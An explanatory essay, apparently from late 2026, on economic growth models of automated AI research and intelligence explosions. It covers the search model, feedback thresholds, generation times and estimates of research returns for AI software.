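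Let f be the density of apples at the agents' current height. If reach rises by a small amount ε, agents pick another f·ε apples, which raise the next generation's reach by b·f·ε. Without further human effort, progress sustains itself if

b · f > 1

With b = 2 and f = 0.8, each gain in reach leads to another that is 1.6 times as large. With f = 0.4, each gain is only 0.8 times the last, and an initial gain of one point grows to five points before progress stops.

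The condition applies only at the agents' current height, so progress can take off where improvements are dense and stall a little higher up, or the reverse. It depends on how many undiscovered ideas lie just beyond the agents' reach, which nobody has measured directly. The general test for acceleration in the next section depends instead on β and on how research effort responds to the frontier.

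### The spring 2026 evidence

Cunningham and Shetty published the model in April 2026, and much of their evidence comes from attempts to train small language models faster. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent running for about two days in a system called autoresearch. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Those 20 cut a larger model's training time by 11%, according to Fortune (2026). Most adjusted existing settings, and Karpathy described them as real improvements but not ground-breaking research. This fits the fast start in Cunningham and Shetty's model, but a single two-day run can't show where the plateau is.

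The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware, has a longer history. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. The official history credits AI agents with a part in four of these records. METR (2026) classified every record by depth and rated none of those four as deep. The two that Cunningham and Shetty cite saved about 1% each, whereas Muon, a new optimisation method that people had developed for the speedrun, saved 21%.

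Four records are too few to show that agents have limited reach. METR found that a third of the records since January 2025 rested on newly invented ideas, and the rest on imported or adapted ones. If agents were no different from other contributors, four records would still include no newly invented ideas about one time in five. METR also cautions that the history doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much people guided the agents.

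In July, METR (2026) ran a better test, starting six AI models from a recent speedrun record and counting the full cost. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. METR spent more than $10,000 on the runs and estimated that humans became cheaper at budgets between zero and $3,000. The best agents were therefore worth a gain of about 1.2% before they fell behind. The search model predicts this crossing, although METR thinks its set-up wasted money on experiments. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did, so reach rose from one generation to the next.

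Even newer models got further. On a version of the speedrun scored by the number of training steps, the AI company Prime Intellect found that Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap between the baseline and the human record, and Fable 5 closed 82%. Fable 5 had closed only 41% after one day but kept improving for more than a week. Closing this gap is easier than beating the record, because people have already shown that the improvements exist and the models may have seen them in training. But the plateau that earlier agents reached was clearly not a fixed limit of AI.

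Wider progress in optimisation did not speed up in the same way. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) tracks seven public measures, including the speedrun, chess software and the theoretical amount of computation needed to multiply matrices, and finds no clear acceleration in any of them. Laboratories may be keeping their best improvements private, so public records could understate the change.

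Reported software vulnerabilities, by contrast, rose sharply. In the security library OpenSSL, 39 were disclosed by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025, and AI had found at least 18 of those 39. Some evidence suggests that AI found the easier ones. In the data-transfer tool cURL, 12 of the 15 vulnerabilities linked to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

### Mathematics as a test of reach

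The apple-picking model is hard to refute unless we can judge an idea's difficulty before an agent finds it, because the model defines a low apple as whatever agents can pick. In mathematics we can judge this in advance, since a famous problem that experts have failed to solve for decades is a high apple by any reasonable standard.

In the spring, the evidence still suggested that AI had limited reach. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Cunningham and Shetty quote, said that AI had helped to solve about fifty of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, mostly the easiest ones, and that some six hundred remained. He expected the next big advance in the models to lead to a few more solutions.

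By August AI had gone well beyond that. METR counts three problems from established lists that AI had helped to solve in 2026. For one, Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century. The others were one problem and half of another from a list kept by Ben Green. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration and still counted six of the seven Millennium Prize problems as open.

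People who held the spring view would not have predicted the results that followed. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002 and which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem that Riemann posed in 1859.

So the claim that AI takes only the easy ideas no longer holds in mathematics. The apple-picking equation can still hold, because L can rise from one generation to the next, but a value of L fitted to the spring evidence would have been badly wrong by the autumn. P versus NP was still open in late November, so agents can't yet solve everything. But humans haven't solved it either, so it doesn't support the model's assumption that people can reach apples that agents can't.

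Agents' results in mathematics may not carry over to AI research, where ideas can be harder to test. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so a laboratory can run thousands of attempts and discard the failures. Confirming a better way to train a large model may take an expensive training run, and a new drug takes years of trials. In the apple-picking model, self-sustaining progress depends on improvements to AI itself. Many of those need experiments on scarce computers, so even agents that are excellent at finding ideas could have to wait for them to be tested.

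## Testing for acceleration when better ideas raise research effort

When an AI agent needs less computing power, the same computers can run more agents, so an improvement in AI can add to the research workforce. A richer economy can also pay for more research. In both cases, φ alone no longer determines whether growth accelerates.

### The threshold for feedback

Suppose research effort R rises by μ% whenever the frontier A rises by 1%, so that R = R₀ · A^μ for some constant R₀. Researchers draw from a fixed Pareto distribution with exponent θ, and each unit of effort makes one draw per period.

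1. Cumulative draws rise at the rate dK/dt = R₀ · A^μ.
2. The frontier is proportional to K^(1/θ), so it grows 1/θ times as fast as K, at R/(θK).
3. K is proportional to A^θ, so this growth rate is proportional to A^(μ−θ).

Multiplying by A gives

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+μ−θ)

When the frontier rises by 1%, researchers make μ% more draws, but each draw is θ% less likely to beat the frontier. The average percentage gain from a success stays the same. Growth therefore accelerates if μ exceeds θ, slows if μ is below θ, and is exactly exponential if the two are equal. Starting from a growth rate of g₀, growth after t years is

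g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (μ − θ) · g₀ · t)

If μ exceeds θ, the denominator reaches zero after 1/((μ − θ)·g₀) years, and the frontier blows up.

The table sets μ to 1, so that effort rises in proportion to the frontier, and starts growth at 20% a year.

| Year | Frontier, θ = 3 | Growth, θ = 3 | Frontier, θ = 1 | Frontier, θ = 0.5 | Growth, θ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 1 | 20% |
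| 5 | 1.7 | 6.7% | 2.7 | 4 | 40% |
| 9 | 2.1 | 4.3% | 6.0 | 100 | 200% |
| 9.9 | 2.2 | 4.0% | 7.2 | 10,000 | 2,000% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.0% | 7.4 | infinite | infinite |

With θ = 3, growth still slows, but feedback makes it slow less. Growth in year 10 is 4.0%, compared with 2.9% if effort had stayed constant. With θ = 0.5, the blow-up comes after 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10 years. Research effort has to reach 100 times its initial level in year 9 and 10,000 times in year 9.9, so an economy that couldn't expand research that quickly would fall below this path well before year 10.

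An economy below the threshold (μ < θ) can still grow very fast. If effort also rises at rate n for outside reasons, such as investment in computers, long-run growth settles at n/(θ − μ). With θ = 3 and n = 3.6% a year, growth is 1.2% a year without feedback (μ = 0), 1.8% with μ = 1 and 36% with μ = 2.9.

### Duplication and spillovers

With duplication, useful draws rise by only λμ% for each 1% rise in the frontier, so the condition becomes λμ > θ. With spillovers of strength γ and no duplication, the condition is μ > θ(1 − γ).

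With both,

λμ > θ(1 − γ)

The right-hand side is β, so the condition is the same as rμ > 1, where r = λ/β. If μ is 1, it reduces to r > 1.

For θ = 3, μ has to exceed 3 when there are no spillovers or duplication. Duplication with λ = 0.5 raises this threshold to 6. Spillovers with γ = 0.8 lower it to 0.6 without duplication, or to 1.2 with λ = 0.5.

### How output turns into research

For most of history the feedback worked through population, as better techniques fed more people, who found more ideas. Today it can work through investment if machines can do the work of researchers and other workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, study an economy where output is A times capital raised to some exponent, and capital includes AI workers. Part of the output funds research and part funds more capital.

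A better technique raises output directly, and investing the extra output in capital raises it again. If the exponent on capital is 0.68 and capital keeps pace with output, a 1% rise in A eventually raises output by 1/(1 − 0.68), or about 3.1%. Research spending rises with output, so μ is about 3.1. Growth then accelerates if r exceeds 0.32, which is roughly the value of r that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the whole US economy. Their general condition for acceleration is that r plus the exponent on capital exceeds 1.

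They consider an exponent μ near 1 reasonable, since an exact copy of every machine and AI worker should produce as much as the original. If so, almost any positive r is enough for acceleration. By contrast, μ was zero in Kortum's 1994 model, where only people could do research.

### Thin tails and a best possible idea

Feedback of this kind can't sustain acceleration if the tail is exponential. After K draws the frontier is about ln K, so K is about e^A, and the growth rate is proportional to

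A^(μ−1) · e^(−A)

However large μ is, the exponential term eventually shrinks faster than the power term grows. Suppose the average draw is 1 and μ = 10, so that doubling the frontier multiplies effort by about a thousand. Growth then accelerates until the frontier reaches 9 and slows after that. It falls to 6% of its peak when the frontier reaches 18, and to about half a millionth of its peak at 36.

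A lognormal tail is also too thin to sustain acceleration forever, but the acceleration lasts much longer. If the log of quality is standard normal and μ is again 10, growth accelerates until the frontier reaches about 18,000. So a long acceleration wouldn't show that the tail is Pareto. A log-Pareto tail, by contrast, is so thick that any positive μ eventually leads to a blow-up.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a similar case, an "intelligence fizzle", as one of several positions. In this view, most search spaces are so vast that each further step in performance takes exponentially more computing. An AI that does w units of work on itself gains log(w), and putting that gain back into research raises it only to log(w + log(w)). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the gain rises from 6.908 to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

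The result that acceleration fizzles out depends on the number of draws being proportional to effort. In Jones's recipe model, each new ingredient doubles the number of draws, so with an exponential tail the frontier is proportional to the number of ingredients. Growth then accelerates if λμ exceeds 1 − ψ, where ψ is the effect of past ingredients on the processing of new ones. If researchers can assess all those combinations, thin tails don't prevent acceleration.

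If the quality of ideas has a finite ceiling, every acceleration eventually ends, because the frontier can't pass it. But the ceiling may matter little until late. With θ = 0.5, progress would stop around year 9 if the ceiling were 100 times the starting level, and about a year later if it were a million times the starting level. So we learn little from knowing that a ceiling exists unless we also know how high it is.

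### One-for-one feedback needs an infinite average

With one-for-one feedback (μ = 1), no duplication and no spillovers, growth accelerates only if θ is below 1. A Pareto distribution has an infinite average whenever θ is 1 or less, so Kortum's assumption that the average quality of an untried idea is finite would by itself rule out acceleration. Duplication makes the requirement stricter, since θ then has to be below λ.

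Each idea has finite quality even when the average is infinite. With θ = 0.5 and a worst idea of quality 1, half of all draws are below 4, one in a hundred is above 10,000, and one in a thousand is above a million. The running average never settles because eventually a new draw exceeds all the earlier ones combined. In a long series, the total of all the draws is on average about twice the best draw.

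This result depends on measuring quality by the research labour it supplies, which makes μ equal to 1. If we measured the square of that quality instead, μ and θ would both halve. The comparison between them would not change, but the squared measure could have an infinite average even where growth slows. The claim is therefore that the average idea must be worth an infinite amount of research labour.

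Some estimates of r for AI research are above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central values of 1.2 to 1.9. The next section discusses their reliability. If these values came from pure search without duplication, θ would be between about 0.5 and 0.8. Half of all successful ideas would then multiply the frontier by at least 2.3 if r is 1.2, or at least 3.7 if r is 1.9.

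Recorded improvements in AI are usually much smaller. The records in the nanoGPT speedrun cut training time by an average of about 4.5% each, which implies a θ of around 22 in a pure search model. The speedrun is one small contest, and entrants choose when to submit, so I wouldn't treat 22 as an estimate for AI as a whole, but it is far above 0.8.

An r above 1 is therefore better evidence against pure search than for ideas with an infinite average. In the speedrun, contributors add most improvements to the existing code instead of replacing the whole method, so each attempt starts from the current best, which is a strong spillover. With θ = 22, r is above 1 only if γ is above about 0.95, and the average idea can still be finite. If researchers choose promising ideas instead of drawing at random, r may not be evidence about the tail at all.

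### AI research as the test case

Once AI does all the research, the supply of research labour is the number of AI researchers that the available computers can run. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how economists write this. If C is the amount of computing power and A is the efficiency with which AI uses it, then

R = C · A

Twice the efficiency gives twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. If C is constant, μ is 1, and substituting into the idea production function gives

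dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ exceeds β, which is again r > 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains why people estimate r from historical growth rates. If algorithm quality has grown faster than research inputs, the same returns should produce acceleration once better algorithms multiply those inputs.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) presented this idea before the economics literature did. It assumes that each unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed by a constant factor, and that computers create knowledge in proportion to their speed. Speed then increases at a rate proportional to its own square and becomes infinite in finite time. This is the equation above with λ = 1 and β = 0, so the result follows from assuming that ideas never get harder to find.

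Ord points out that this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. It leaves out research that makes AI more capable, so he treats it as something of a lower bound. But it also makes an explosion look easier by treating labour as the only input, when researchers also need computers for experiments. Nobody has established whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. If they do, according to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion.

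### Tasks that AI can't do

Machine labour is also only part of research if people or laboratory equipment still have to do some of the work. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into tasks, some for people and some for machines, and examines how much faster a fixed budget produces results when the machines improve. (He is not the Jones who wrote the recipe model.) In the main example, progress depends on the harmonic average of what researchers achieve on each task, so the slowest tasks count most. With two equally important tasks, making one infinitely fast only doubles output.

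When machines become slightly more productive, research output rises by the percentage gain multiplied by machines' share of research spending. Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in rich countries, which leaves at most about one third for machines. A 1% gain in machine productivity therefore raises research output by at most about a third of 1%.

The share also falls as machines improve, because they do their tasks more cheaply and the budget shifts to the tasks people still do. The table uses Benjamin Jones's formulas and holds the set of automated tasks constant. Its last column shows the effort feedback if machine productivity rises one for one with the frontier.

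| Machine productivity | Rate of progress | μ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (today) | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 times higher | 1.7 times | 0.14 |
| 100 times higher | 2.0 times | 0.05 |
| 10,000 times higher | 2.2 times | 0.005 |
| Unlimited | 2.25 times | 0 |

Since μ falls towards zero, it eventually drops below any positive θ, so every acceleration ends if the set of automated tasks is fixed. The limit of 2.25 is also optimistic, because non-labour inputs include microscopes and buildings. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, unlimited AI output on those tasks would speed up progress by 44%.

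Benjamin Jones concludes that the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. If AI took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do and all machines became infinitely productive, progress would be up to 4 times as fast. If AI took over 90% of them, the limit would be 225 times. The speedup would vary by field, because thinking is nearly all of the work in pure mathematics or software design, but drug development needs many experiments.

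The harmonic average has some support. In earlier work, Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of fields, and the median estimate was close to the strength that the harmonic average implies. But those estimates came from differences between the people on research teams, so applying them to machines assumes that machines combine with people in the same way that people combine with each other.

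In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models automation as advancing along with AI. As the frontier rises, AI uses its computers more efficiently, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks without ever reaching zero. That share limits total research, and in the calibrated model the limit rises about sixfold each time the share halves. Efficiency determines how much AI labour is available to bring research closer to the limit.

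In the long run, μ in this model is the smaller of two responses to a 1% improvement in AI: the percentage rise in efficiency and the percentage rise in the ceiling. Acceleration therefore requires both to be large enough. If only efficiency improves, human tasks limit progress, and if only automation advances, a constant supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli's calibration suggests that the ceiling is rising more than fast enough for growth to accelerate, but that efficiency is almost exactly on the borderline. Growth accelerates without limit in 49% of the simulations. The simulations leave out any shortage of computing power for experiments or training, so 49% is better read as the chance that unautomated tasks and diminishing returns don't prevent acceleration.

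### Several technologies at once

Better software, better chip designs and more chip factories all increase the number of AI researchers. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the odds that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

A simple extension of the search model shows how linked technologies help each other. Suppose the amount of AI labour is the efficiency of software multiplied by the performance of chips, and a constant share of that labour works on each. The tail exponents are θ₁ for software and θ₂ for chips. After K draws on each, software efficiency is proportional to K^(1/θ₁) and chip performance to K^(1/θ₂). AI labour is proportional to their product, so growth accelerates if

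1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ > 1

When both exponents are 1.5, neither technology could accelerate alone, since 1/1.5 is 0.67, which is below 1. Together they reach 1.33, so growth accelerates without bound. Both distributions have finite averages, so an infinite average is necessary only when a single technology has to sustain the feedback loop alone.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition for explosive growth in a network of research sectors where progress in one makes research in others more productive. Their model also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

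They then run a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. In it, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a blow-up within six years. Bottlenecks don't reverse this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. This condition is compatible with Benjamin Jones's result, which assumes that the set of automated tasks changes once and then stays fixed.

The same logic applies to organisations. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements shared between AI developers can make the whole group's progress self-amplifying even if no single developer's progress is. An estimate of r for one laboratory, or for software alone, could therefore be below 1 while the combined system accelerates. Measuring the combined feedback is harder, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists it as an open question.

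### The time it takes to go around the loop

The blow-ups in this section all come from equations in which an improvement helps researchers as soon as they find it. Ord objects that real feedback takes time, because someone has to design, train and deploy a new AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*.

Let A_n be the frontier after n rounds. Each round adds an amount that depends on the frontier at its start:

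A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If every round takes a year, there are only ten rounds in ten years. Each round adds a finite amount, so the frontier is finite in year 10 and at any other date, however steeply the function f rises. This fits the earlier finding that a fixed distribution allows a blow-up only if researchers make infinitely many draws by some date.

The table applies the argument to θ = 0.5, μ = 1 and initial growth of about 20%. In the right-hand column, research effort rises only once a year, when a new generation of AI arrives.

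| Year | Frontier, continuous feedback | Frontier, yearly generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 100 | 18 |
| 10 | infinite | 38 |
| 12 | – | 390 |
| 14 | – | 160,000 |
| 15 | – | 260 million |

The blow-up disappears, but the logarithm of the frontier eventually doubles every year, which is double-exponential growth. In the continuous power-law equation, growth is either no faster than exponential or it blows up. With a fixed generation time, the same feedback gives double-exponential growth whenever μ exceeds θ.

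A blow-up is possible again if rounds shorten fast enough. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If the nth round takes 1/n years, infinitely many rounds would take infinitely long, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. It grows slowly, and the first thousand rounds take only about 7.5 years.

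Ord proves that the frontier blows up if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the frontier grows without limit as the rounds continue. If the generation times have a finite sum, adding just 1/n to the frontier in round n is enough. But if the nth round takes 1/n years, the times have an infinite sum, so the frontier doesn't blow up even if every round multiplies it by 2^A.

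Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Rewriting the software around an AI model can take seconds, but such changes soon run out unless the model itself improves. Better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can now take three months or more. They say that improving a model after its main training might avoid this delay, though nobody knows how far that can go.

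Generation times can still fall a long way before they reach a minimum. Ord sketches a path where progress starts at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI shortens each round, and settles at a much faster exponential rate once rounds can't get any shorter. Eventually the frontier nears some limit and levels off. This path assumes that each round improves AI by a constant percentage. If the percentage rises from round to round, growth keeps accelerating even after generation times stop falling.

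Delays also do little to prevent growth that is very fast but not accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu find that an economy with cheap AI workers could grow by more than 30% a year even if investments took several years to pay off. Ord likewise warns that AI research could be dangerously fast even if the shape of the progress curve didn't change, for instance if each year brought a decade's worth of human-only progress.

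Double-exponential growth is possible with continuous feedback too, but only for unusual equations. Ray Kurzweil proposes one in *SingularityisNear Appendix*:

dA/dt = k · A · log A

The growth rate is then k · log A, which itself grows exponentially at rate k, doubling about every seven years if k = 0.1. Kurzweil thinks the extra factor of log A describes a network effect, and he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. In the search model, the equation arises if μ equals θ and each researcher's output rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Hans Moravec reached a similar conclusion in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, where x grows as a double exponential if its rate of change is x(1 + log x), but becomes infinite in finite time if its rate of change is any power of x above 1.

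Whether an equation blows up is a poor guide to how fast growth will be in the near future. If dA/dt is proportional to A^1.001 and growth starts at 20% a year, A takes 5,000 years to blow up, and its growth rate takes 2,500 years to double. Kurzweil's equation never blows up, but it gives far faster growth for most of those 5,000 years.

Rising growth rates also don't imply that a blow-up is approaching. If AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, the frontier would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. A blow-up depends on how the feedback behaves however high the frontier gets, so measurements over a limited range can't prove or rule it out. Ord suggests requiring leading AI laboratories to report their generation times, since a minimum generation time would rule out a blow-up whatever the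 value of r.

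## Estimating how fast ideas get harder to find

Applying the condition for acceleration, rμ > 1, requires numerical estimates. Economists estimate r and β by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast research on it grew. The arithmetic is simple, but reasonable people measure progress and research differently, and their choices can move r from well below 1 to well above it.

### Research productivity

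The best-known estimates come from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If λ is 1, the idea production function makes this ratio δ·A^(−β), so it falls by β% when A rises by 1%. Therefore

β = annual fall in research productivity / annual growth of A

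For the whole US economy, A is total factor productivity, the output that a given combination of labour and capital yields. Since the 1930s the number of researchers has risen 23-fold while growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or more than 5% a year. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years took over 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat fell by about 5% a year on average. Cancer and heart disease research showed a similar decline, but Bloom and colleagues measured its output in years of life saved, which doesn't convert into a β in the same way.

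| | Growth of A per year | Fall in research productivity per year | β | Research for each doubling of A, compared with the doubling before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US economy | 1.6% | 5% | 3.1 | 8.6 times |
| Crop yields | 1.3% | 5% | about 4 | about 16 times |
| Chip density | 35% | 7% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |

Research productivity falls at nearly the same annual rate in all three rows, yet β is about twenty times as high for crops as for chips. Chip density doubled every two years, so a similar annual decline in productivity came with far more progress in chips than in crops. The annual rate of decline is therefore weak evidence about whether feedback could overcome it.

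### Converting β into a tail exponent

In the pure search model, λ is 1 and β equals θ, so θ = 1/r. The economy-wide r of about 0.32 gives a θ of about 3.1 and a φ of about −2.1. Half of all successful ideas would then improve on the previous best by more than 25%, and about one in nine would more than double it. Kortum's 1994 calibration for private business gave a θ of 2.8, using slower growth rates for both research and productivity.

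The same conversion gives an absurd answer for chips. With θ = 0.2, half of all successful ideas would multiply transistor density by more than 32, and the average multiple would be infinite. The industry advanced in much smaller steps, each building on the last, so spillovers were strong. If half of all improvements at least doubled density, θ would be 1, and a spillover exponent γ of 0.8 would bring β down to 0.2.

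Duplication also changes the conversion. Growth rates determine r, and β equals λ/r, so a λ of 0.5 halves the economy's β from 3.1 to about 1.6. If the search distribution is fixed, θ is also about 1.6. The estimate of 3.1 therefore holds only if researchers never duplicate each other's work.

### Choosing what to measure

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to estimate these exponents, and much of it is about what to count.

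On the output side, they suggest choosing a unit in which exponentially growing research eventually produces exponential progress. Chess strength, for example, is measured in Elo points, and for the program Stockfish a gain of about 99 points is equivalent to doubling computing power. Elo is therefore a logarithmic measure of efficiency, and using it as A would show diminishing returns that disappear when A is efficiency itself. Either unit is legitimate, as long as the effort feedback μ uses the same one.

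Total factor productivity is even harder to measure, because economists can't observe it directly. They infer it from the output growth that labour and capital don't explain. In one dataset, China's total factor productivity grew 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004, while in another its growth was about zero. Any estimate of r for China would vary just as widely depending on the dataset used.

Research effort is no easier to measure. Bloom and colleagues divide US investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to get a rough number of researchers. But a graduate in 1949 was not the same kind of worker as a graduate in 2015. They also wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because they couldn't assemble a single data series covering all the research behind it, which included work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

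When a field is young, a narrow count of researchers usually grows faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Faster growth in effort gives a lower estimate of r. Progress may also increase research effort, if people move into a field because it looks promising. Erdil and colleagues looked for a variable that would isolate the effect of research on progress, but didn't find a convincing one.

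Lags between research and its results matter when research effort has recently started growing faster. If effort has always grown at the same rate, we can use this year's growth rate or the one from ten years ago and get the same estimate. But suppose efficiency grows by 90% a year and research staff by 85%, while staff grew by only 40% a year when people did the work behind today's gains. Using the current rate of staff growth gives an r of about 1.1, while using the earlier rate gives about 2.3.

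### Growth rates that have not settled

Dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of R gives r only if the growth rate of A has settled at its long-run level. The chess engine Stockfish is a case where it hasn't. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23%, so division gives an r of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fit the full equation, they get 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

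The gap arises because a constant number of tests would also have produced progress, but dividing the growth rates attributes all progress to the growth in testing. If r is 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, so this estimate implies that its progress would have had to slow down.

The full equation avoids the problem by adding up all the research between two dates:

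A₂^β − A₁^β = β · δ · (sum of R^λ from date 1 to date 2)

In the pure search model, this means that A^θ is proportional to cumulative draws. The equation has three unknowns, β, λ and δ, so solving it requires at least four observations of A, and more if the data are noisy.

### Why time series can't separate λ from β

More observations don't help much if A and R rise together. When both grow exponentially, a high λ (large returns to extra researchers) with a high β (steeply diminishing returns) fits the data exactly as well as a low λ with a low β, as long as the ratio λ/β is the same.

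US data come close to this extreme, with a correlation of 0.974 between productivity and research effort in Bloom and colleagues' series. Erdil and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that a correlation of ρ reduces the effective sample size for estimating the two exponents separately to 1 − ρ² of the actual size. By this rule, the 67 years of data are about as informative as three years would be if productivity and research effort were uncorrelated.

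The fitted values are 5.4 for β and 1.3 for λ, with standard errors of 2.5 and 0.8. The ratio λ/β looks much more precisely estimated, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, but only if λ is assumed to be positive. The data can't reject a λ of zero, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Someone with other reasons to believe that research drives productivity can still use the ratio, but the series gives only weak support for that belief. Critics of the whole finding have emphasized this weakness.

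The ratio also doesn't determine how fast growth would accelerate. Chan and colleagues average estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or an r of about 1.4. Assuming that AI does all the research and that software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, they find that progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. If researchers duplicate each other's work and λ is really 0.5, the same r implies a β of 0.36. These values fit historical growth rates equally well, but by the same method the tenfold speed-up takes about 3.7 years.

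### Estimates for AI software

Software is where r matters most for acceleration. The table gives central estimates. Those for vision, reinforcement learning, logic solvers, linear programming and chess come from Erdil and colleagues. The language-model estimate comes from a 2025 Epoch AI article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, as Tadepalli reports it.

| Field | r | Range | Research for each doubling, compared with the doubling before |
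| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 2.3 times |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | 1.9 times |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.6 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | 1.5 times |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | 1.4 times |
| Logic (SAT) solvers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 1.2 times |

If research effort rises one for one with efficiency, growth accelerates when the value in the last column is below 2. Most of the central estimates are below 2, compared with 8.6 for the US economy. Chess has by far the best data, with 255 observations of efficiency and daily counts of tests, and is the only field with a central estimate below 1.

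The estimates for the four middle-quality cases (vision, reinforcement learning, logic solvers and linear programming) each compare a single average rate of improvement with the number of people who published papers on the subject. For logic solvers, the rate comes from combining a remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the two-year doubling time of chips. Because they have so little data, Erdil and colleagues start with a very wide range of possible exponents and use the one observation to narrow it. This works only if the equation is right, and one observation isn't enough to test that.

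Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from several of the same estimates and adds a rough one for algorithms in general. The median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems while computer science employment and degrees grew by about 7%, which gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson say r could be up to twice as high after counting improvements made after a model's main training run, and up to twice as high again after counting capabilities that efficiency figures don't measure. Their best guess is an r of about 1 to 4.

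They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays constant, because past researchers had increasing computing power for experiments. The adjustments up and down are judgements, and they are as large as the differences between the measured values. On a logarithmic scale, 1 is near the middle of the final range.

### One rate of progress, five values of r

For language models, the disagreement is mostly about how fast algorithms improve. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors collect several estimates of this rate and assume that research effort, counting both staff and computing power, has roughly tripled each year. Dividing the logarithms of the two annual growth factors gives the last column.

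| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main training run, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Main training run, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Main training run, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All software improvements | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All software improvements, Epoch AI's February 2026 figure | 10 times | 2.1 |

The gap between the first two rows points to a deeper problem, because measured progress depends on the size of the model and on the older method used as the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that important improvements such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, save far more computing power in large models than in small ones. Efficiency has risen by a factor of tens of thousands for developers at the frontier, but by much less for those who train small models. Some of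 the apparent return to research may therefore come from using bigger computers.

Tadepalli shows how much the estimate of r could depend on whether it counts efficiency gains that depend on scale. These account for a factor of 2,700 in the 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, leaving a factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year. Dividing that by growth in research staff of 86% a year (in logarithms) would make r about 0.1, and software feedback would die out immediately.

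That figure is probably too pessimistic as a forecast. Developers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have larger computers every year. Cunningham and co-authors point out that researchers with a fixed stock of computers would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs. Nobody knows how many such methods there are.

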